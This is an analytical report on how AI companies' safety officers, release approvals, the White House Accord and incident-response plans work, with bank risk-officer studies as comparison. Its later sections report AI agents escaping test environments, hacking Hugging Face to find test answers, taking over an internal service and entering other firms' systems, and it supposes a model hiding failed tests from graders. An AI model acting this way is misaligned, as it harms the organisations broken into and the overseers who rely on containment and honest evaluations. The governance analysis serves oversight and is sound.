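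Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They first worried that dropping the pause would make the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, but they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and argue that it could have promised minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for the most capable models.

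Other critics have been less forgiving. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively.

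Those examples show that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself, but they don't replace a rule. Under the old policy, an RSO who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a sentence that required a pause. In most situations the RSO must now persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefits, while the company has strong commercial reasons to continue. The critics are right that this weakens the officer's position, even if Anthropic is right that it could not have kept every promise.

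### When the officer interprets the text

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on interpretation. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling here means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a year of doubled progress would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must compare the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.

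On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

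Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold. If Mythos 5.2 is not past it, a report on Mythos 5.2 does not trigger that duty. But the duty to delay when no competitor is close also applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a model past the threshold, so an expectation about future models could meet that part of the condition. Deciding how the determination affects each duty is the kind of judgement call the RSP gives to the RSO.

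Outsiders can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic recognised the change almost four months late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company acknowledged it had not always noticed faster progress immediately.

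The November announcement offers some support for Williams and Freund's argument, since Anthropic did declare a threshold crossed when less was at stake than under the old policy. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, and leaving out something so important could have exposed it to claims from investors. The declaration doesn't show which reason mattered more.

Interpretation can also change when a different person takes the role. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, published in November 2026, identifies Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's RSO. McCandlish also held the role before Jared Kaplan, so he must have returned to it at some point. The change required no amendment because the policy does not name the holder. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised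 a report on where the company stood against its RSP.

Smaller interpretations of the policy may never become public. Since early 2026, Anthropic's employees have been able to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. This is a sensible way to prevent mistakes, but the company has not promised to publish the answers. Over time, these answers could become a second set of rules that only the employees who asked know about.

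### Announcing a wider job

In December 2025, OpenAI widened the apparent scope of its Head of Preparedness role without changing its framework. In advertising the job, Sam Altman wrote that the company had seen "a preview" that year of how models could affect mental health, and he also mentioned computer security, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that the job included mental health.

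The Preparedness Framework has never matched that description. The April 2025 edition tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not mental health. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves out mental health.

Adding mental health would have been difficult under the framework's criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either happens at once or cannot be remedied. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions over several months can do serious harm, but the harm is usually gradual and affects people one at a time. OpenAI addresses such harm through its standard safety tests, and in October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to those tests for future models.

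Altman's announcement widened what the public could expect of the Head of Preparedness, but it gave the post no new authority. If the new head had found that a model was harming vulnerable users, no Preparedness threshold would have applied and the SAG would have had no duty to review the evidence, though the head could have warned Altman, as any senior employee could.

Anthropic made a comparable commitment in the autumn of 2026 to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that this work has begun and that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Version 3.4 of the RSP predates the commitment and does not mention embedded evaluators. Until Anthropic amends the policy, the RSO has no explicit duty to ensure they get the access they need.

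### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

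- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

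The structure resembles the three lines model with a board committee on top, but the signatories did not promise to appoint a safety officer. They can put an existing officer in charge of the internal team, create a new post or divide the work among several managers.

The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the administration's approach as light regulation, which Trump characterised as corporate "self-policing".

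The original text contained no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
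| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the promises easier to check, but most are dates for starting work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and learn nothing from the audit until summer. The board meeting is only an aim, although a company that already has a safety committee should be able to arrange one easily.

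### One clause, from the Accord to the control room

The signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise followed several such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

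The wording changed in December. According to CNA (2026), the White House statement refers to controls ensuring that models do not access digital or technical systems in "unexpected ways". The drafters may have meant the same thing by both words, but the choice can lead to different results. If a company has already warned that its model sometimes works around permission checks, another instance would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The September wording clearly covers that case and is the better basis for a standard.

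By 31 December, each company must announce how it will implement such controls, and by 31 January it must have minimum standards for them. A useful standard would be specific enough to test, unlike "We monitor our models for unusual access." For example, it might require the company to block every outgoing connection from a test environment except those on an approved list, and to alert a named person within minutes if a model tries another route.

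The internal team would then have to test whether the controls work. It could try to get out of the test environment, see whether the alarm goes off, and return a week later to check that engineers have closed any hole it found. The external auditor could repeat some of these tests, and the board committee would hear about both sets of results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor, so six companies may each end up with a different version of the standard.

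It is less clear whether the team will be independent of the people whose work it checks. The Accord distinguishes the teams that operate the controls from the team that makes sure the controls work. In December the companies agreed to form a team "to monitor model safety", which could mean either job. If the same people do both jobs, the checking adds little.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made clear who is responsible when a model escapes containment, and this clause could settle that. Anthropic's RSO could lead the internal team, but would then be checking controls they had helped to approve. An executive outside both security and research would be a better choice, provided the RSO receives the findings before approving the next Risk Report.

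A company can also give the clause legal force by writing its January standards into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because that law would then require it to comply with them. Standards kept in an internal document remain part of a voluntary promise.

### What regulators can add

New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the state's amended RAISE Act. The Act requires companies to describe their internal governance "in detail", and a rule could specify that this includes the title of the person in charge of the safety framework, that person's reporting line and any power they have to delay a release.

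The department has created duties for officers in this way before. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to designate a chief information security officer (CISO). The department issued the regulation under its general powers over the financial industry, without a statute ordering each bank to have a CISO. Since a 2023 amendment, the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive have had to sign the company's yearly compliance filing.

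It probably has less freedom with AI developers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had made a policy choice that the legislature had repeatedly failed to make. The legislature removed from the RAISE Act both the duty to designate senior personnel and the ban on unreasonably risky deployments. A rule that restored either would invite the same objection. A disclosure rule would be much easier to defend.

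Guidance has less force than a rule. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent financial companies a letter explaining how its cybersecurity regulation applied to threats from AI. The department stated that the letter imposed no new requirements, so a company could violate only the regulation itself. But a company that did so after the letter was sent would struggle to claim that it hadn't understood the regulator's view.

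The European Commission's AI Office can influence mandates in a similar way. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so companies have good reason to pay attention to it. New guidance could clarify whether a vice president is senior enough to be the monitoring executive described in the Code of Practice, or whether someone with research duties can ever do the job. Companies could still argue for another arrangement, but they would know in advance that the AI Office disagreed.

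The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt binding common rules for general-purpose models if no adequate code of practice is available. The Commission judged the present Code adequate in August 2025, so it has little reason to use that power soon. A non-binding explanation of who may monitor whom is more likely for now, and the AI Office could write it in a page or two.

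## Can the officer stop a release, and does independence help?

No major AI company has published a rule that lets its safety officer stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in the strongest position, because the RSO and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together. OpenAI's safety teams can only advise, and since July 2026 they have worked under a vice president who is also responsible for research. Studies of banks suggest that risk officers reduce risk when they have high rank and direct access to the board, but also that a bank can take more risk after appointing one.

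### Four kinds of power

A safety officer with a veto can alone block a model's release. Under joint approval, two people must consent, so each formally has a veto, but one may be the other's boss. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. An officer with a right of appeal can take a disagreement to the board, which can overrule management.

These powers differ most in what happens to a release while people still disagree about it. Suppose a release is due on Friday, and on Wednesday the safety officer learns that the model's filters for weapons questions fail in Korean. If the officer has a veto or must approve the release, it is delayed. If the officer only advises, the release goes ahead unless the chief executive steps in. A right of appeal helps only if the release has to wait for the board's answer. Otherwise, millions of people might already be using the model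 by the time the directors meet.

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Veto | OpenAI's board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Directors depend on management for information |
| Joint approval | Anthropic's RSO, with the chief executive | No published rule for a deadlock |
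| Collective approval | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | A group decides, not a named officer |
| Approval by senior management | Microsoft's executive officers, Meta's leadership team | The same people may want the release |
| Advice | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Others make the decision |
| Appeal to the board | No published right for Anthropic's RSO or OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | An officer would have to go over the chief executive's head |

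The table omits Amazon and xAI because their 2025 frameworks describe who receives evidence or manages risks rather than who can stop a release.

OpenAI's directors have more power than anyone on its safety staff. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, would join the committee. He will also be a non-voting observer on the operating company's board.

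Google has several bodies with different powers. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. Several senior people could therefore object to a release, but it is hard to tell from outside whose objection would be enough to stop it.

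Advice can have more influence than its formal status suggests. OpenAI's framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group can expect colleagues to find out. But the same framework makes the chief executive responsible for providing the resources for safety work, so the advisers depend on the person they advise for both their budget and their appointments.

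A right of appeal to the board is easy to add and would help most where an officer only advises. Safety staff at OpenAI who disagree with management can write to the directors, but management can proceed without waiting for a reply. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their concerns to the Safety and Security Committee only after OpenAI had dismissed them in October 2026.

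A full veto has drawbacks too. An officer who held one would take the blame for every delay, and a company required to create the post might appoint someone unlikely to use the veto. Joint approval at least forces two people to argue about the evidence. It works best if a third party learns of every deadlock, which Anthropic's policy does not require.

### Has an officer ever blocked a model?

Companies held back models several times in 2026, but none of the public accounts shows a safety officer overruling management. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why. Safety staff presumably had some influence, though Jain may have been explaining someone else's decision. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its Mythos model. Both presented these as company decisions.

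The lack of a documented refusal does not prove that the officers are powerless. A good officer would rarely need to block anything, because a team that expects a refusal will fix its filters before asking for approval. Companies also have little reason to publicise a dispute between their safety officer and their chief executive. Without such a record, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the RSO's share in the final decision has ever changed an outcome.

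There is better evidence of companies bypassing or rushing the people who were supposed to check a model. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early GPT-4 model, although a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had not reviewed the test. Microsoft denied this when the *New York Times* asked in 2024, then confirmed it after the article appeared. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a planned launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

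In the Bing case, the joint board had the right to approve releases, which OpenAI's advisers do not have now. That right made no difference because nobody asked for the board's approval. An officer's approval protects the public only if engineers cannot launch a model without it, for example because the release system requires the officer's electronic signature.

### OpenAI moves safety into research

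Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. Wired reported his departure on 10 July, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes the preceding reorganisation more fully. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

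Chen gave coordination as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them much closer together, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

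Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and the evaluations of dangerous capabilities for the Preparedness Framework. Stan also notes that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

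Heidecke's portfolio included both making models safer, for example by designing reward systems, and judging whether they are safe enough, for example by testing whether they can help to build a weapon. People often call both kinds of work "safety". OpenAI moved both into research, although the arguments for doing so apply mainly to the work of making models safer.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. These accounts don't show that the reorganisation caused the escapes. But a company investigating them needed to know who was in charge, and the reorganisation was changing that.

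### Does the new structure fit the EU Code?

The EU's Code of Practice presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. Glaese has both research and safety in her title, so OpenAI could not rely on that presumption if it named her as the monitoring executive. She would fit better as a risk owner.

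Another executive might still satisfy the presumption. Jackson Chen (2026) noted in Engadget's *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* that OpenAI still had a separate Head of Preparedness. OpenAI also lists a chief compliance officer and a general counsel in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and neither post normally involves building models. A compliance chief would be independent enough of research but would need expert staff to judge, say, whether a biological test was hard enough.

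The Head of Preparedness has the right expertise but may not be senior enough to be the monitoring executive, who must belong to top management. OpenAI has not disclosed whom the Head of Preparedness reports to after the reorganisation. In August the research leaders for the main severe risks reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese when the reorganisation began. If the Head of Preparedness also reports to Jain, then OpenAI's most plausible candidate for monitoring executive is three levels below the chief research officer.

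Read literally, the Code bars the monitoring executive from being responsible for research, but not from reporting to someone who is. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, though, and the Code also asks companies, in Measure 8.3, to promote "a healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include incentives and "sufficient independence" for the staff who assess and reduce risks. A regulator who accepted the reporting line under Measure 8.1 could still question it under Measure 8.3.

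OpenAI can argue that it complies without relying on the presumption, because its directors, the Safety Advisory Group and outside evaluators together provide enough monitoring. Compliance would be easier to show if it named an executive from outside research.

### Earlier influence or a freer hand?

Safety staff who first see a model when it is finished can do little except approve it, object to it or add filters, while those who work with the researchers can change how it learns. Suppose a model starts hiding failed tests from its graders halfway through training. Safety staff in the same group as the researchers might notice within days and change the rewards. A reviewer in another department might read about it in a summary two months later, after the company has spent the money and scheduled the launch.

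Researchers may also speak more freely to colleagues than to inspectors. An executive responsible for both research and safety can move computing power from training to testing without negotiating with another department, but can move it back just as easily.

Gizmodo offered a generous interpretation of the July changes, which is that the industry is immature and the points where safety work is needed keep shifting as OpenAI learns how to build its products. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster. The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, about three months after the merger, fits the generous interpretation, because a company that had moved safety into research to sideline it would have been less likely to abandon a finished model over its alignment.

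The main objection is to the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, the chief research officer. A warning from Jain's staff therefore has to pass two executives responsible for research before it reaches the chief executive, Sam Altman. Each could weaken the warning without suppressing it, by describing the problem a little more calmly than the person who found it.

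The executives responsible for a model also influence the promotions and budgets of the staff who judge it. Most people would hesitate to tell their boss that the boss's most important project of the year is not ready, especially if the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about dangerous capabilities usually is.

Chen's reasons can support the opposite conclusion. When a company trains models faster and releases them more often, it has less time to test each one, and the pressure on testers grows. That is when it most needs someone who can say no to a release without disrupting their own manager's schedule. Better coordination would help the two groups share information, but they can coordinate while reporting to different managers.

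OpenAI could keep most of the benefits by dividing the work differently. The people who train models to behave well belong in research, where they can influence a model from the start. The people who run the Preparedness evaluations could work in the same building, with full access to the models and data, but report to an executive outside research. Anthropic has the same problem at a more senior level, because the co-founders it has chosen as RSO helped build its models.

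### Evidence from banks

There are too few AI companies and disasters to measure whether independent safety officers make models safer. Banks offer better data because many appointed chief risk officers in the 1990s and 2000s, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed which banks had taken too much risk.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 1995 and 2010. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

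Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and share returns, and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk was measured by the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. Using the previous year's score reduces the chance that the results reflect banks strengthening their controls in response to losses. The results could still arise because cautious banks both lend carefully and give their risk officers more power.

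In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Valentina Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared share returns and return on equity at about 370 US banks during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results, so an independent board apparently helps little unless someone tells it about problems.

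In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed about 150 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that after appointing a chief risk officer, banks held more of the new and complex derivatives that later caused heavy losses. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

They suggest two reasons. Many risk officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and in the models of the time the new derivatives looked like a good way to do that. Trading desk managers may also have become less careful once somebody else was responsible for watching risk. Psychologists have found a similar effect in individuals, called moral licensing, in which people feel freer to misbehave after doing something virtuous.

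These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened when a bank appointed a risk officer, Ellul and Yerramilli at how powerful the risk function was, and Aebi and colleagues at whom the officer reported to. All three studies are consistent with a bank that appointed a junior risk officer under the chief executive, bought more derivatives because its models rated them acceptable, and then did badly in the crisis.

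The outcomes also differ. Banks choose their derivative holdings in good times, and some derivatives reduce risk, whereas a fall in the share price during a crisis shows how a bank's decisions turned out. Banks also did not appoint risk officers at random. A bank that already planned to trade more derivatives might have hired a risk officer to manage them, in which case the appointment did not cause the trading.

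The comparison between banks and AI companies has limits. Much of a bank's loss falls on its own shareholders, so a risk officer who cares only about the bank still has a reason to prevent it. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. An AI safety officer who considered only shareholders' losses would therefore do too little, even if they reported directly to the board. Banks also have decades of data on bad loans and supervisors who examine their books, whereas an AI safety officer has to judge dangers that have not yet happened.

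The explanations in the study by Pernell and colleagues apply to AI companies more easily than its numbers do. A product manager who knows that a safety team will test a model may test it less. A safety officer who sees the job as finding a way to release each model will usually find one. The bank studies are a reason to judge an AI company by the officer's rank and access to directors rather than by whether the post exists. Anthropic's RSO has rank but no published right to go to the board alone, and OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has neither on paper.

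Space flight is a closer parallel to the release of a model, because managers must decide on a set date whether to launch. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the official investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The recommendation was based on expert judgement after one accident, not on a measured effect, but the board had studied in detail how an organisation full of capable engineers convinced itself to accept a known problem.

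### Three lines for AI companies

Before any AI company had published a safety framework, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued for using the three lines model in AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He observed that it is often unclear who in such a company is responsible for managing risk. He argued that the model could help find and close gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and enable the board to oversee management better.

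The argument about gaps still applies. Anthropic's public documents name no officer responsible for the risk of attacks that people carry out with its models, and a list of risks with an owner and a monitor for each would immediately reveal this gap. Schuett's point about the board is harder to act on because it depends on people who are willing to tell directors things that the chief executive might prefer to explain to them directly.

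Schuett later argued separately for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors tell directors whether the company's risk management works, and they can also serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

Neither article reports an experiment. Schuett relied on practice in other industries, and some of the banks that failed in 2008 also had risk managers and internal auditors. Critics of the model have long complained that it can spread responsibility so widely that everyone relies on someone else to catch a mistake. Pernell and colleagues have much the same worry. The remedy is to give each line its own staff and its own route to the board.

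OpenAI's July reorganisation put people from the first and second lines under one vice president, which makes an independent third line more important. Anthropic says it will "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it implements its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this falls short of an independent third line. The company does not specify who carries out the review, so the RSO could end up reviewing work that they oversee.

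Little research has measured how AI companies apply the three lines in practice, and most assessments rely on the companies' published frameworks. For example, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, reviewed the version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* released in April 2026. It found that the update improved the framework overall, partly by requiring stronger security against insiders, but judged the new section on governance thin. It concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. A more useful study would interview staff in each line and ask when they last changed a decision.

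### Pay and shares

An officer with a good reporting line can still have strong financial reasons to approve a release. The pay that OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness included equity in the company. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was reshaping its leadership ahead of an expected stock-market flotation. Delaying an important model at such a time could cost the officer a lot of money, and the colleagues whose support the officer needs would lose money too.

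Anthropic requires much more independence from outside reviewers than from its own officer. Neither an organisation hired to review a Risk Report nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also warns against reviewers whose income depends entirely on it and similar companies. Sam McCandlish, whom NDTV identified as RSO in November 2026, is a co-founder and meets none of these criteria.

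No employee could pass them, because every employee depends on the company for a salary, but a company can reduce the conflict of interest. After the financial crisis, international regulators in the Financial Stability Forum recommended that banks pay their risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee. The US Federal Reserve requires large bank holding companies to pay chief risk officers in a way consistent with an objective assessment of risk. An AI company could pay its safety officer in fixed cash, or in shares that the officer cannot sell for several years, so that a launch this month has little effect on the officer's pay.

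Equity can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Vox reported in May 2024 that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

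### Turnover

OpenAI has lost most of the people who led its safety work in 2024. The list below combines Gizmodo's timeline with accounts from PYMNTS and Axios.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people | May 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | Led work on the company's readiness for AGI | October 2024 |
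| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | 2024 |
| Andrea Vallone | Led safety research on mental health | Late 2025 |
| Joshua Achiam | Led the Mission Alignment team, then chief futurist | July 2026 |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Led safety teams; chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025 | July 2026 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | By August 2026 |

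Weng left to start a company, and a source told Axios that the wider wave of executive departures in the summer of 2026 was an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Leike left in open protest, accusing OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

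The Head of Preparedness post has been especially unstable. Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela each held it for about nine months, and it then stayed empty for roughly ten months. A new officer needs time to learn which tests are reliable and which exceptions the company made last year. Someone who expects to stay for nine months may also prefer not to start a long fight over a model due for release after they leave.

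Low turnover also has risks. Both of Anthropic's known RSOs, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders, so the company has kept experienced people in the role and avoided the instability at OpenAI. But people who have worked together since founding a company may find it harder to believe that a friend is wrong.

Resignation is the only power that every safety officer has. It can alert the public, as Leike's did, and the threat of it may persuade a chief executive to wait. But an officer can use it only once, and the company then loses an internal critic. After seven or eight departures, outsiders also learn less from another one than they did from the first.

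Making the officer harder to remove would be a better protection. EU banking law forbids a bank to dismiss its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. The presumption in Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice applies without any such safeguard, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one for its safety officer. Anthropic could add it by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to replace the RSO. OpenAI could give the same power to its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair would then hear the officer's side before the officer left.

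## What must the officer do after a serious incident?

After a serious incident, a frontier developer has to contain the harm, decide within days whether the law requires a report, find the cause and repair its safeguards. The laws place these duties on the company, not on a named person, so the officer's role depends largely on the company's internal plans. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models reached outside systems during tests, and the companies' accounts show how some of those plans worked in practice.

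### The disclosures of summer 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment the company believed was sealed. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and disclosed this publicly the next day.

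OpenAI investigated, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked its findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour and published a separate report. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2026).

The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models did this without breaking out of the test machines, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Irregular began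 its own investigation, and Anthropic planned an independent review by METR.

Meta disclosed a similar break-out within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

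### Detection and triage

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, a case can begin with an automated alert, an employee's concern, a user's complaint, or a call from a regulator or journalist. Staff then triage the case by deciding whether it is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.

Triage was the weak point in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's August technical report describes several warnings that came before the company understood what was happening. The "agents" in the table are models that act on their own through software tools.

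| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
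| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had also taken control of it | Security staff took the service offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June decision is the most instructive because the staff on call already knew about the message board. They had traced the alert to one of the company's own tests, which can reassure a security team. Someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately were helping each other.

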